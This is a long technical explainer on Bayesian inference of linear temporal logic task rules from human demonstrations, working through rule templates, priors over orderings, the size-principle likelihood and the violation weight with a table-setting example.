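# Bayesian inference of linear temporal logic task rules from demonstrations by Markov chain Monte Carlo

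## The problem before 2018: many rules fit the same demonstrations

Bayesian specification inference infers the rules of a task from demonstrations, which are recorded performances of the task. A person carries out the task several times, and a program assigns a probability to each set of rules the person may have been following. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for robots that learn by watching people. The method represents the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

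A woman sets a small table with a plate, a bowl and a fork. She must keep her hands clear of a centrepiece in the middle, and she must put the plate down before the bowl, which sits on top of it. The fork goes to one side and could be placed at any time, but she always places it last. A robot that watches her set the table five times sees the same order each time. From the recordings alone, it cannot tell which parts of that order are required and which are only her habit.

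Most research on learning from demonstrations aims to learn a policy (which action to take in each situation) or a reward function (a score for situations), which leaves the task's rules implicit. Shah and colleagues begin by observing that someone who learns a video game from a friend understands what a mission requires well before playing it competently, and they wanted a robot to have that kind of understanding. An engineer can also read an explicit rule, a monitor can check new performances against it, and planning software can build a controller that satisfies it.

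### Traces and linear temporal logic

A motion-capture system delivers numbers, namely the positions of the objects and of the person's wrists at each instant. Write x for all of them together. A labelling function f turns x into a row of yes-or-no facts, α = f(x), and each such fact is a proposition. The table needs four: *clear* (the hands are clear of the centrepiece), *plate* (the plate is in its place), and likewise *bowl* and *fork*. The sequence of rows over one performance is a trace. Here is the woman's, cut down to four steps:

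| Step | What has just happened | clear | plate | bowl | fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | true | false | false | false |
| 1 | she places the plate | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | she places the bowl | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | she places the fork | true | true | true | true |

The researcher writes f by hand. Shah and colleagues assume that f and the full list of propositions are known, which makes their program's task considerably easier because it doesn't have to learn that the plate's position matters.

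Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for checking computer programs. Any proposition is a formula, and larger formulas combine smaller ones using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and operators for time. X ("next") refers to the next step, while G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until") can refer to steps further ahead. A formula is true or false at each step, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0.

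G *clear* requires *clear* to be true at the current step and every later one. It is true in all four rows of the table, so the trace satisfies G *clear*. The trace does not satisfy G *plate*, because the plate is missing at step 0. F *fork* requires *fork* to be true at some step from now on. The trace satisfies it because *fork* is true at step 3, though it is false at steps 0 to 2.

Expressing an order requires the operator U ("until"). The formula ¬*bowl* U *plate* ("no bowl until the plate") holds because *plate* is first true at step 1 and *bowl* is false at every step before that. The reverse order, ¬*plate* U *bowl*, fails because *bowl* is first true at step 2, but *plate* is already true at step 1.

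Now suppose that she leaves and nothing ever reaches the table. The bowl never went down before the plate, yet ¬*bowl* U *plate* is false, because "until" requires its right-hand side to come true at some point. The ordering formula therefore implies F *plate*. A weaker operator, W, drops this requirement. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, write "x always precedes y" as ¬y W x, which is true if y never happens or if ¬y U x holds. Shah and colleagues use the stronger operator, U.

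Their printed definition of U is a little stricter than the usual one, since it requires the left-hand side to still hold at the step where the right-hand side becomes true. Someone who sets down the plate and bowl at the same moment satisfies the usual "until" but breaks the stricter one. LTL originally described infinite runs, but a demonstration ends, so "eventually" has to mean "before the recording ends". De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that LTL read this way is less expressive than it looks, though this doesn't affect formulas as simple as those above.

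### What correct demonstrations cannot settle

Seven simple clauses hold on the woman's trace: her hands are always clear; the plate, the bowl and the fork are each eventually placed; and the plate precedes the bowl, the plate precedes the fork, and the bowl precedes the fork. Any subset of these joined with "and" also holds, which gives 2⁷ = 128 candidate formulas. Some are logically equivalent, since plate-before-bowl already implies that the plate is placed. The strictest candidate is the conjunction of all seven clauses, and the loosest is the empty formula, which has no clauses and accepts everything, even a bare table. The rules she has in mind have five clauses and fall between these two.

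Watching her do the same thing another fifty times would rule out none of the 128 formulas. But if she once put the fork down first, then the plate and the bowl, that trace would violate both clauses about the fork's order and show that the order was only a habit. Only the 2⁵ = 32 formulas without those clauses would remain. The strictest of the 32 is her own set of rules. The other 31 are looser, and no correct demonstration can rule them out, because any trace that satisfies all her rules also satisfies any subset of them. Correct demonstrations therefore cannot prove that she is following a rule rather than a habit.

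A labelled failure, by contrast, rules out formulas that are too loose. Suppose the robot sees the bowl placed first, then the plate, then the fork, and learns that this was wrong. The trace satisfies every clause except plate-before-bowl, so any formula without that clause would wrongly accept it and can be ruled out. With correct demonstrations alone, a learner needs some other reason to prefer strict formulas to loose ones. Shah and colleagues used the size principle, under which data give more support to a hypothesis that fits them if it permits fewer possibilities. This preference can lead the learner to mistake a demonstrator's habits for rules. In their table-setting test, one inferred formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon, which was not part of the task.

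*Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023), a later and longer account of the method, names this ambiguity as one of two main difficulties. According to the paper, more and longer demonstrations reduce the ambiguity but are not always available in real applications. The other difficulty is that there are too many possible LTL formulas to try them all.

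### Earlier specification miners

Software engineers had long faced a similar problem, because programmers seldom write down how their programs should behave. The literature on recovering such rules from records of behaviour is large. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* started from a pool of over 3,000 papers published between 2000 and 2024. Shah and colleagues count the work behind two tools, Texada and TempLogIn, among the closest to their own.

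Texada takes a log of program runs and a template with blanks. It tries every way of filling the blanks with events from the log, and prints each filled-in formula that is true on all the runs. Lemieux and Beschastnikh give an example with four runs of a program that uses a queue. For the template "x always precedes y", the tool prints four formulas: creating the queue precedes each of the three other operations, and adding an item precedes removing one. If the events were the three placements at the table, it would print plate before bowl, plate before fork and bowl before fork, without ranking them.

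A longer example in the same paper uses a log of 87 runs of a stack, a store from which a program removes the most recently added item first. Texada found that in every run a call to remove an item came before any call to add one. This pattern fit the log but would be a bad rule for stacks. Lemieux and Beschastnikh acknowledge that correct and incorrect regularities can be hard to tell apart, and suggest that the tool may need filters.

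Texada's "confidence" score is a frequency. It takes the points in the log where a formula could have failed and gives the share where it did not. By default, the tool keeps only formulas that score 1. A habit without exceptions scores 1, just as a rule does, and so can a formula with hardly any evidence behind it. In *General LTL Specification Mining*, Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh (2015) mine the rule that authorisation always follows a guest login from a log of four login runs, only two of which contain a guest login. A user can ask for the underlying counts, which would reveal this, but they don't give the probability that the rule belongs to the specification.

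The better objection to Texada is that it gives no measure of uncertainty. Shah and colleagues also object that it treats each time step as one string, so that n propositions turn into 2ⁿ distinct strings and the output becomes hard to interpret. This seems too strong, because Lemieux and Beschastnikh describe an option for reading several propositions at one time step, and use it on a log that records the states of five concurrent processes together.

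TempLogIn comes from control engineering and works on continuous measurements. Its formulas use signal temporal logic, which attaches time windows to "always" and "eventually" and puts thresholds on measured quantities, so the program can infer the important boundaries from the data. *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (Kong, Jones and colleagues, 2014) tests it on 600 simulated cattle tracks. Some of the cattle reached the right pasture, and others strayed through a gap in the fence onto a neighbour's land. The formula for the strays picked out animals that stayed beyond 25.00 metres on one axis and below 58.99 on the other for certain periods. The program had no prior information about the gap, which was at 25 and 60.

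*Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior* (Kong, Jones and Belta, 2017) describes a search over a graph of formulas ordered from strict to permissive. The program begins with every formula that contains a single threshold. It tunes the numbers in each one by simulated annealing, a randomised optimisation method, to reduce a penalty that grows with the formula's length and with how far each misclassified signal is on the wrong side. If no formula classifies well enough, the program drops those with the highest penalties, extends the rest with one more threshold, joined by "and" or "or", and repeats the process. The search is breadth-first, so it tries all candidates of one length before any longer ones. It therefore needs many rounds to reach a formula for a task with a dozen clauses, and in a comparison by Shah and colleagues, the longer searches did not finish within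 a day.

The cost function also explains why TempLogIn needs bad examples as well as good ones. With only good examples, a single threshold set so loosely that every signal passes would make no errors and be as short as a formula can be, so the search would stop at this nearly empty formula. Kong and colleagues also offer a variant for unlabelled data that penalises permissive formulas, which is similar to the size principle. They tested it on 50 simulated train journeys, 7 of which involved an attack on the brakes, and it separated the attacked journeys from the others without error. The data still included bad examples, though they were unlabelled. Both versions return only one formula and do not show how close the next-best formulas came.

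### Degrees of belief

What Shah and colleagues wanted was a probability for each candidate formula. Bayes' theorem supplies the form of the calculation. For a formula φ and demonstrations D,

P(φ | D) = P(φ) · P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) · P(D | φ′)

where the sum runs over all candidate formulas φ′. P(φ) is the prior, the probability of the formula before anyone has seen a demonstration. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these demonstrations if φ were the true set of rules. Their product, divided by the sum so that all the results add up to 1, is the posterior P(φ | D).

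A posterior over formulas can show that a rule is probable even when the most probable formula omits it. In an invented example, three candidate formulas remain for setting the table, all of which require the three objects in place and the hands clear. The first has no rule about order and a posterior probability of 0.40. The second also requires the plate before the bowl and has 0.35. The third requires the full order of plate, bowl, fork and has 0.25. A robot that kept only the first formula, the most probable one, could start with the bowl. But the other two both require the plate before the bowl, so the probability that this is a rule is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

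The same sums also give the probability that a performance no one has demonstrated is acceptable. Placing the plate, then the fork, then the bowl is acceptable under the first two candidates, so the probability is 0.75. For any performance that starts with the bowl, it is 0.40. Shah and colleagues consider this the advantage over earlier miners, because a robot can distinguish a near-certain failure from a doubtful case.

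The theorem alone does not remove the ambiguity. For any two candidates, the sum cancels, so the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods. If every formula that fits the demonstrations has the same likelihood, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the woman's five identical performances do not change the prior odds between the 128 formulas.

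## The 2018 model: rule templates and the priors over them

Computing a posterior requires a set of candidate formulas and a prior probability for each. LTL has infinitely many formulas, and hardly any describe a rule that someone might follow while setting a table. Shah and colleagues therefore consider only formulas made by filling in three templates and joining the resulting clauses with "and". Their prior is a short random program that generates these formulas, and each formula's prior probability is the chance that the program generates it.

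### The templates

The templates come from software verification. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, tool builders and student projects, and found that 92% matched one of their eight patterns. Shah and colleagues use three of these patterns: universality (something holds throughout), existence (something happens at some point) and precedence (one thing comes before another). The specifications covered areas such as communication protocols, operating systems and databases, so the 92% figure is not evidence that three patterns are enough for household tasks.

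| Template | Formula | Example at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G τ | The hands stay clear of the centrepiece |
| Conditional completion | π → F ω | If the meal includes dessert, the dessert spoon ends up in its place |
| Conditional order | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | If the meal needs the plate, no bowl until the plate |

The Greek letters stand for propositions. τ is a fact that should stay true. ω marks a finished subtask, such as an object in its place. π is the condition, evaluated at the start of the performance, under which the subtask matters. The order template uses the operator U, whereas Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online list from the same pattern project, writes precedence with the weaker W.

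Shah and colleagues give the dessert spoon as an example in their 2023 account. When there is no dessert, π is false, and the clause is true whatever the person does, even if they set out a dessert spoon. A demonstration of such a meal therefore gives no evidence about the spoon rule. In the running example, every meal needs the plate, the bowl and the fork, so the conditions are always true and the clauses reduce to the simpler ones in the previous section.

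All the order rules of a task form a precedence graph. An arrow from the plate to the bowl means that the plate has to be in place before the bowl, and the arrows may not form a loop. The dinner table in the experiments had the arrows large plate → small plate → bowl. One order clause for each arrow is enough only if the meal needs all three pieces. In that case, the two clauses together imply that the large plate comes before the bowl. If the meal doesn't need the small plate, the small plate's condition is false, which switches off the clause that puts the small plate before the bowl. The remaining clause covers only the two plates, so the bowl could go down before the large plate.

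Shah and colleagues avoid this by writing a clause for each object paired with every one of its descendants, which are all the objects that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The clause from the large plate to the bowl then still applies when the small plate drops out. This method needs more clauses. A chain of k objects has k(k − 1)/2 order clauses, which is 3 for three objects but 28 for eight, and the likelihood in the next section counts all of them.

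### Three priors over orders

The random program draws the three kinds of clause independently. It includes each possible "always" clause with probability p_G and each possible completion clause with probability p_E, and Shah and colleagues set both to 0.8. The woman's table has one "always" clause and three completion clauses. The program includes all four with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 and none of them with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so this part of the prior strongly favours strict formulas.

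The program draws a whole precedence graph for the order clauses, because tossing a separate coin for each clause could produce a loop, with the plate before the bowl and the bowl before the plate. Shah and colleagues offer three ways of drawing the graph.

The single-chain prior puts all the objects in a random order and makes that order compulsory. With three objects, each of the six orders has a probability of 1/6. The woman's real rules don't fix the fork's place in the order, so their prior probability is zero, and their posterior probability stays zero whatever the demonstrations show. This prior suits a task only if an engineer already knows that its order is completely fixed.

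The chain-set prior (Algorithm 1 in the paper) also begins with a shuffle. The program then goes along the row and, after each object, cuts the row with probability p_part = 0.3. The objects between two cuts form a chain with a compulsory order, and no rule connects one chain with another. Three objects leave two gaps where a cut makes a difference:

- With no cut (probability 0.7² = 0.49), all three objects form one chain. There are six possible orders, each with a probability of 0.49/6 ≈ 0.082.
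- With one cut (2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42), two objects form a chain and the other is free. There are six such ordered pairs, each with a probability of 0.07. "Plate before bowl, fork free" can arise from the row plate, bowl | fork or from fork | plate, bowl, and each contributes 0.035.
- With two cuts (0.3² = 0.09), there is no rule about order.

That makes 13 cases, and their probabilities add up to 0.49 + 0.42 + 0.09 = 1.

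The woman's own five-clause rules therefore have a prior probability of 0.41 × 0.07 = 0.029. The strictest formula, which also contains her habits with the fork, has a prior probability of 0.41 × 0.082 = 0.033. The prior favours this over-constrained formula by 7 to 6. The empty formula has a prior probability of only 0.00014.

The forest prior (Algorithm 2) allows the order to branch. A forest is a set of trees. In each tree, an object must precede everything below it, while objects on separate branches can come in any order. The program shuffles the objects and inserts them one by one. If the shuffled order is plate, fork, bowl, the plate starts a tree. The fork can join that tree, with a weight equal to the tree's size, 1, or start a new tree, with the weight N_new = 5, so it starts a new tree with probability 5/6. If it does, the bowl's weights are 1 for the plate's tree, 1 for the fork's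 and 5 for a new one. The bowl then goes under the plate with probability 1/7, which creates the rule "plate before bowl". When an object joins a larger tree, it goes below the root, and the program repeats the draw among the branches there to decide how far down.

Shah and colleagues compare this to the Chinese restaurant process, a standard random process in which each new customer either starts a new table or joins an occupied one with probability proportional to the number of people already there.

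There are 19 different loop-free sets of order rules for three objects. The table groups them by shape and gives the probability of each individual set under the printed algorithms and settings.

| Rule about order | Cases | Single chain | Chain set | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three in a fixed order | 6 | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.001 |
| One pair in order, the other object free | 6 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
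| One object before both of the others | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Two objects, in either order, before the last | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No order | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.595 |

The forest column contradicts Shah and colleagues' description of the forest prior, which says that it gives more probability to longer chains than the chain-set prior does. With N_new = 5 and three objects, the printed algorithm gives the six full orders a combined probability of 0.008, compared with 0.49 under the chain-set prior. With eight objects, formulas average 11.3 order clauses under the chain-set prior and fewer than 5 under the forest prior. A much smaller N_new would produce long chains, so the code used in the experiments may have differed from the printed algorithm.

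The experiments did yield more superfluous order rules with the forest prior, possibly more because of the shapes it allows than because of its probabilities. If a person always begins with the large plate and varies the order of the rest, a forest can put the large plate before all seven other pieces, which adds seven clauses that fit every demonstration. A chain set can put it before only one of them, because a longer chain would also fix an order among the others.

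### The number of candidates

Eight objects and one hazard give eight completion clauses and one "always" clause, and these nine clauses have 2⁹ = 512 subsets. Each subset can be combined with any order the prior allows. There are 8! = 40,320 single chains, 394,353 chain sets and 9⁷ = 4,782,969 forests. The chain-set prior therefore covers about 202 million formulas and the forest prior about 2.4 billion. With ten objects, the chain-set prior would cover about 120 billion.

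Restricting the orders to chains and forests keeps these numbers down. Eight objects have 431,723,379 different loop-free orders, about 90 times the number of forests. A poster by Shah and colleagues starts from all loop-free graphs and then introduces the three restrictions.

The space of formulas is so large that even the correct formula has a very small prior probability. In the real table-setting task, the reference specification has all nine basic clauses and the chain of large plate, small plate and bowl. The chain-set prior gives this formula a probability of about 1 in 350,000.

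### What the model takes as given and what it cannot express

The program selects from clauses that a person has prepared. Besides the propositions and the labelling function, Shah and colleagues supply the templates, the lists of possible hazards and subtasks, and the condition for each subtask. In the table-setting task, the condition π recorded whether a piece had to go on the table for that meal, and the researchers set it before each demonstration. The completion clause for the bowl then amounts to "if the bowl has to go on the table, it ends up there". This left little to infer about completion, so most of what could be learned from the demonstrations was in the order clauses.

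The three templates cannot express many ordinary rules. They cannot express "Wipe up any spill", for example, because a spill can happen at any time and the templates' conditions are evaluated only at the start. That rule would need the response pattern of Dwyer and colleagues, and "Stir twice" would need their bounded existence pattern. In 2023, Shah and colleagues said that the fixed templates limit what the method can express, and suggested adding other common patterns to the library.

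A formula joins its clauses only with "and", so it also cannot express that satisfying either of two clauses is enough. An engineer can sometimes put the "or" inside a proposition, for instance by defining ω as "a mug or a glass is in its place", but then the engineer, rather than the program, has found the rule.

Other researchers have built learners that do find "or". In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) use a solver instead of task templates to search all LTL formulas up to a certain size. Their program allows for a sensor having misread up to k truth values in each trace, and it looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one corrected version of each. In their tests, the results were closer to the reference formulas than those of a method that treats the traces as accurate. But the program needs bad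 examples as well as good ones, and it returns a single formula with no posterior.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) keeps a template but lets it contain alternatives. The procedure inferred placement rules from demonstrations by participants in a human study. A looser template, which admitted more formulas, produced exactly the same rules each time. This is some evidence that a template can be fairly narrow without distorting the result, at least for that kind of task.

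The priors also exclude rules in which two steps can happen in either order but must both precede a third, although the order template can express them. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) mentions an electronic device whose battery and circuit board can be installed in either order, as long as both are in place before the enclosure closes. The correct formula has the clauses "battery before enclosure" and "board before enclosure". If a robot sees demonstrations of both orders, no chain with both clauses fits them, because the chain would also have to put the battery and the board in a fixed order. A forest cannot contain both clauses, because each object in it hangs from at most one other. Every candidate that fits the demonstrations therefore lacks at least one of the clauses, and a robot that acts on the most probable formula could close the enclosure before the board is installed.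 More demonstrations would not help, because the correct formula has zero prior probability.

### Priors that know what the objects are

All three priors treat the objects as interchangeable. Under the chain-set prior, the plate must precede the bowl with probability 0.07 + 3 × 0.49/6 = 0.315, and it must precede the fork with the same probability. Anyone who knows that the bowl sits on the plate would consider the first rule far more likely. If the woman never varies her order, the demonstrations don't distinguish the two rules either, so this knowledge would have to come from the prior.

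Röfer and colleagues use physical evidence. Their program recovers precedence graphs without LTL, and the graphs can take any loop-free form, including that of the battery and the board. For each pair of steps, it first uses the observed orders to compute the probability that one step tends to precede the other. If one step comes first in all five of five demonstrations, this probability is 0.98. The program then checks whether the objects in one step matter to the other, for instance because one object's final position depends closely on where another one stands. If it finds no such link, it multiplies the probability by 0.05, so the result is low even when the steps always occur in the same order.

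They tested this on 16 short tasks and 8 longer ones of up to 14 steps, with two to seven demonstrations per task. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect graph and falls when arrows are missing or superfluous. They mainly compared their program with an older method that treats every observed order as compulsory until a demonstration contradicts it. When they deliberately picked demonstrations with similar orders, their program scored 0.92 on the longer tasks and the older method scored 0.82. When the demonstrations of those tasks were well varied, the older method did better once it had more than three. Knowledge about the objects thus seems to help most when demonstrators have strong habits or there are very few demonstrations.

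A language model is another possible source of such knowledge, and a much broader one. The most direct approach is to have it translate a written instruction into LTL. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but that these often fail to capture what the instruction meant. One tool in the survey, NL2LTL, only has to assign each instruction to one of a set of pattern templates, a restriction similar to the 2018 model's. Demonstrations could rule out mistranslations, but only those that conflict with what the person did.

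*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) starts from demonstrations alone. A vision-language model generates candidate explanations from one to three demonstrations, written as short Python programs. Applied to a scene, each program produces a specification in a small fragment of LTL, made up of facts to achieve, steps to take in sequence and constraints to maintain. A planner then scores each candidate by how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would be if the person had that aim. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats.

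In one task, the robot had to learn from three demonstrations, without any description, to put utensils upright in a pot in order of size. The 2018 model could only have learnt an order among particular utensils, such as the spatula before the brush. A program that sorts by size also works for utensils the robot has never seen.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional benchmark of sorting and arranging tasks and on a real robot arm. After one demonstration, its success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning with a vision-language model alone. After three, it was 28 points higher. The competing methods also used a vision-language model, so the gain is evidence for the scoring and revising and does not measure the quality of the model's prior.

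This prior is also harder to inspect than the one from 2018, because the vision-language model influences the result through the programs it proposes rather than by assigning a probability to each possible program. The final weights add up to 1 over the small pool of proposed programs only, so a high weight can mean that a rule is right or that the alternatives were poor. A rule that the model never proposes gets no weight. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that their loop is not a formal sampling procedure and leave Markov chain Monte Carlo over programs to future work.

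## How the likelihood scores satisfied and broken demonstrations

Under the chain-set prior, the strictest rules for the woman's table start slightly ahead of her real ones, and both fit everything she has done so far, so the likelihood has to decide between them. Shah and colleagues treat the demonstrations as independent. The likelihood of the whole set is then the product of the likelihoods of the single demonstrations. (Their 2023 paper prints the prior P(φ) inside each factor as well, but its worked example leaves it out, so this is probably a misprint.)

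The true probability of a demonstration depends on how the objects and the person's arms can move, and on that person's habits. Shah and colleagues had no model of either, and they wanted a substitute that would work for any task. Their likelihood depends only on whether the demonstration satisfies the formula and how many clauses the formula has.

### The size principle

The idea comes from the psychology of learning. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied how people guess a concept from a few positive examples. He asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some numbers under 100 and rejects the rest. They saw one or more numbers the program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept various others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2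 and 64, nearly all of them settled on the powers of two, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" fit those examples just as well.

Tenenbaum explains this by assuming that each example is drawn uniformly at random from the concept. If the concept h has |h| members, any particular series of n examples from it has the likelihood 1/|h|ⁿ. There are six powers of two under 100 (from 2 to 64) and about fifty even numbers. One example therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6 ≈ 8.3 to 1, and four examples favour it by 8.3⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. "Even numbers" remains possible, but four random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two.

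He compared this model with two simpler ones. The first ignores size and gives every concept that fits the examples the same likelihood. The second keeps the size principle but uses only the smallest concept that fits, instead of averaging over all that fit. The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in people's ratings, the model without size for 74%, and the smallest-concept model for 47%. Ignoring size did not worsen the fit after one example, but the model without size could not explain why people became so much more definite after four.

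The examples in that experiment were random. The woman at the table sets it the same way every time rather than drawing at random from all the acceptable ways, but a learner that applies the size principle will count each repetition as a new draw that could have come out differently.

### Counting clauses instead of performances

Applying the principle exactly requires knowing how many performances each formula permits. Shah and colleagues instead count the combinations of truth values that a formula's clauses can take. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations, and only the one in which every clause is true satisfies the formula. Without other information, they treat all the combinations as equally likely, which they justify by Laplace's classical interpretation of probability.

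The likelihood then follows in two steps. If there are M possible performances altogether, a formula with N clauses permits M/2ᴺ of them. A demonstrator who picks one of these at random produces any particular one with probability 2ᴺ/M. M is the same for every formula, so it cancels when the program compares two candidates. This leaves a score for each demonstration:

- 2ᴺ if the demonstration satisfies the formula
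- ε, the violation weight, if the demonstration breaks it

Under the complexity-based likelihood, each clause added to a formula doubles its score, as long as the demonstration satisfies the longer formula too. If it doesn't, the score falls to ε, the violation weight, however many of the other clauses are true. This weight is above zero so that a single mistake by the demonstrator does not permanently rule out a formula. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a later paper on the method, describes the score as an approximation. The score applies to acceptable demonstrations, and performances that a teacher has labelled as failures need a different one.

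Shah and colleagues compare this with a complexity-independent likelihood, which is 1 − ε if the demonstration satisfies the formula and ε otherwise. This is Tenenbaum's model without the size principle, but with some tolerance for errors.

### The woman's table, scored both ways

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every candidate contains the clause about the woman's hands and the three completion clauses. The candidates then differ only in their rules about order, for which the chain-set prior allows 13 possibilities. Her usual order (plate, bowl, fork) breaks eight of them. If ε is very small, these eight have almost no posterior probability after the first demonstration, which leaves five.

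The formula with the full order has seven clauses, those with a single order rule have five, and the one without any order rule has four. Their likelihoods all share a factor of 2⁴ for the four fixed clauses, which cancels. After three demonstrations, the full order's prior times its likelihood is 0.082 × 8³ ≈ 41.8. The product is 0.07 × 2³ = 0.56 for each of the three single order rules and 0.09 for no order rule. Dividing 41.8 by the sum of all five products gives the full order a posterior probability of 96%.

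| Rules about order | Prior | Complexity-independent, any number of demonstrations | Complexity-based, after 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, bowl, fork | 8% | 21% | 56% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Plate before bowl only (her real rules) | 7% | 18% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| Plate before fork only | 7% | 18% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| Bowl before fork only | 7% | 18% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
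| No order | 9% | 24% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

The complexity-independent likelihood removes the formulas that don't fit the demonstrations but doesn't change the relative probabilities of those that do. The formula requiring the full order has a posterior probability of 21% after one demonstration and would still have 21% after a thousand. This is too low if the order really is compulsory, and the most probable formula is the one that requires no order.

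The complexity-based likelihood has the opposite problem. After five identical demonstrations, the woman's real rules have a probability of less than one in a thousand, and the full order, which includes her habit with the fork, is almost certain. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the full order by 4, because it has two more clauses than her real rules. The prior has little effect, since it favours the full order by only 7 to 6.

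How much this matters depends on how the formula is used. A robot that always puts the fork last will never break the woman's real rules, and Shah and colleagues say that superfluous order rules, in general, do not lead to incorrect behaviour. But a monitor using the same formula would reject a correct table setting if the guest started with the fork.

Suppose that after the first three demonstrations she puts the fork down first, then the plate and the bowl. Only two candidates fit all four demonstrations. "Plate before bowl" scores 0.07 × 2⁴ = 1.12 and the formula with no order scores 0.09, so the probability of her real rules rises from 1.3% to about 93%. Under the complexity-independent likelihood it would be only 44%, behind the formula with no order. The size principle helps here because she varied only the order that her rules leave free. Shah and colleagues rely on such variation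 when they expect a larger set of demonstrations to include some that break a wrong formula. More demonstrations from someone who never varies the order would only make the wrong formula more probable.

### How much a broken demonstration costs

The 93% depends on the value of ε, and the published value is puzzling. The 2018 paper, a 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version all print

ε = 4 × log 2 × (|T| + |Ω| + ½|Ω|(|Ω| − 1))

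where |T| is the number of possible hazards and |Ω| the number of subtasks. The bracket is the largest number of clauses that a formula could have: one for each hazard, one for each subtask and one for each pair of subtasks. For the woman's table this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so with the natural logarithm ε is 19.4. For the experiment with eight objects it is 37, and ε is about 103.

A violation weight of 19.4 makes no sense in the complexity-independent likelihood, because a satisfied formula would get a negative score, 1 − 19.4 = −18.4. In the complexity-based likelihood, the formula with no order rules has four clauses, so it scores 2⁴ = 16 when a demonstration satisfies it but would score 19.4 when a demonstration breaks it. A demonstration that knocks the centrepiece over would therefore support the formula more than one that satisfies it.

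Longer formulas lose only a little under this literal reading. When the woman starts with the fork, the full order scores 19.4 and "plate before bowl" scores 2⁵ = 32. Because three earlier demonstrations each favoured the full order by 4 to 1, it would still have a posterior of 91% after this one broke it.

The expression makes more sense as a penalty on the logarithm of the score. If a demonstration breaks a formula with all seven clauses, the score is then e raised to the power −4 × log 2 × 7, which is 2⁻²⁸. This matches Shah and colleagues' stated aim that one broken demonstration should cancel four satisfied ones. Each demonstration that satisfies the formula multiplies its score by 2⁷, so four of them give 2²⁸, and one violation brings the product back to 1, which is also the score of the empty formula, which has no clauses.

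The learner usually has to decide whether to add a rule to a formula that already fits, and offsetting a violation then takes more satisfied demonstrations than it does against the empty formula. On the demonstration that starts with the fork, the full order scores 2⁻²⁸ and the woman's real rules score 2⁵, which puts the full order behind by a factor of 2³³. Each demonstration in her usual order recovers a factor of only 4, so it takes 17 of them to make up for one violation. Formulas that differ by a single clause need even more. "Plate before fork" falls behind the formula with no order rules by a factor of 2³² and recovers a factor of 2 with each demonstration, so it needs 32.

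A severe penalty is reasonable if the data are clean. When every demonstration is known to be acceptable, a formula that forbids one of them is wrong. The only reason to keep it is that a sensor may have misread the scene or the person may have made a mistake.

The experiments probably did not use this penalty, though. With all 71 demonstrations of the dinner table, the most probable formula contained one superfluous rule, fork before spoon, which four demonstrations broke. This formula has 13 clauses and the reference specification has 12, so the other 67 demonstrations multiplied the formula's likelihood relative to the reference by 2⁶⁷. With the logarithmic penalty, ε would be 2⁻¹⁴⁸ and each violation would divide that ratio by 2¹⁶⁰, putting the formula far below the reference. With ε = 103, each violation divides it by 40, and the formula scores far above the reference.

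Taking the printed number literally thus reproduces a result that the sensible reading does not. A penalty that counted one violation as heavily as four satisfied demonstrations in every comparison would also have kept the fork rule, since four violations would cancel only 16 of the 67 satisfied demonstrations. Alternatively, the search may have stopped at a poor formula. The papers do not show which of these happened, and anyone reusing the method should choose a new ε.

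### Where the coin-toss assumption fails

The factor of 2 for each clause assumes that a random demonstration satisfies each clause with probability 1/2, independently of the others. This is exactly right for a single rule about the order of two objects. If a person places a plate and a bowl in random order, the plate comes first half the time.

A factor of 2 per order clause no longer matches the size principle when several order rules overlap. The full order of plate, bowl and fork has three order clauses, so it gets a factor of 2³ = 8. The size principle would give it 6, because three objects have only six possible orders. Two of the eight combinations of truth values cannot occur. For example, if the plate comes before the bowl and the bowl before the fork, the plate cannot come after the fork. With a factor of 6 instead of 8, the full order's posterior probability after three demonstrations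 would be 91% instead of 96%.

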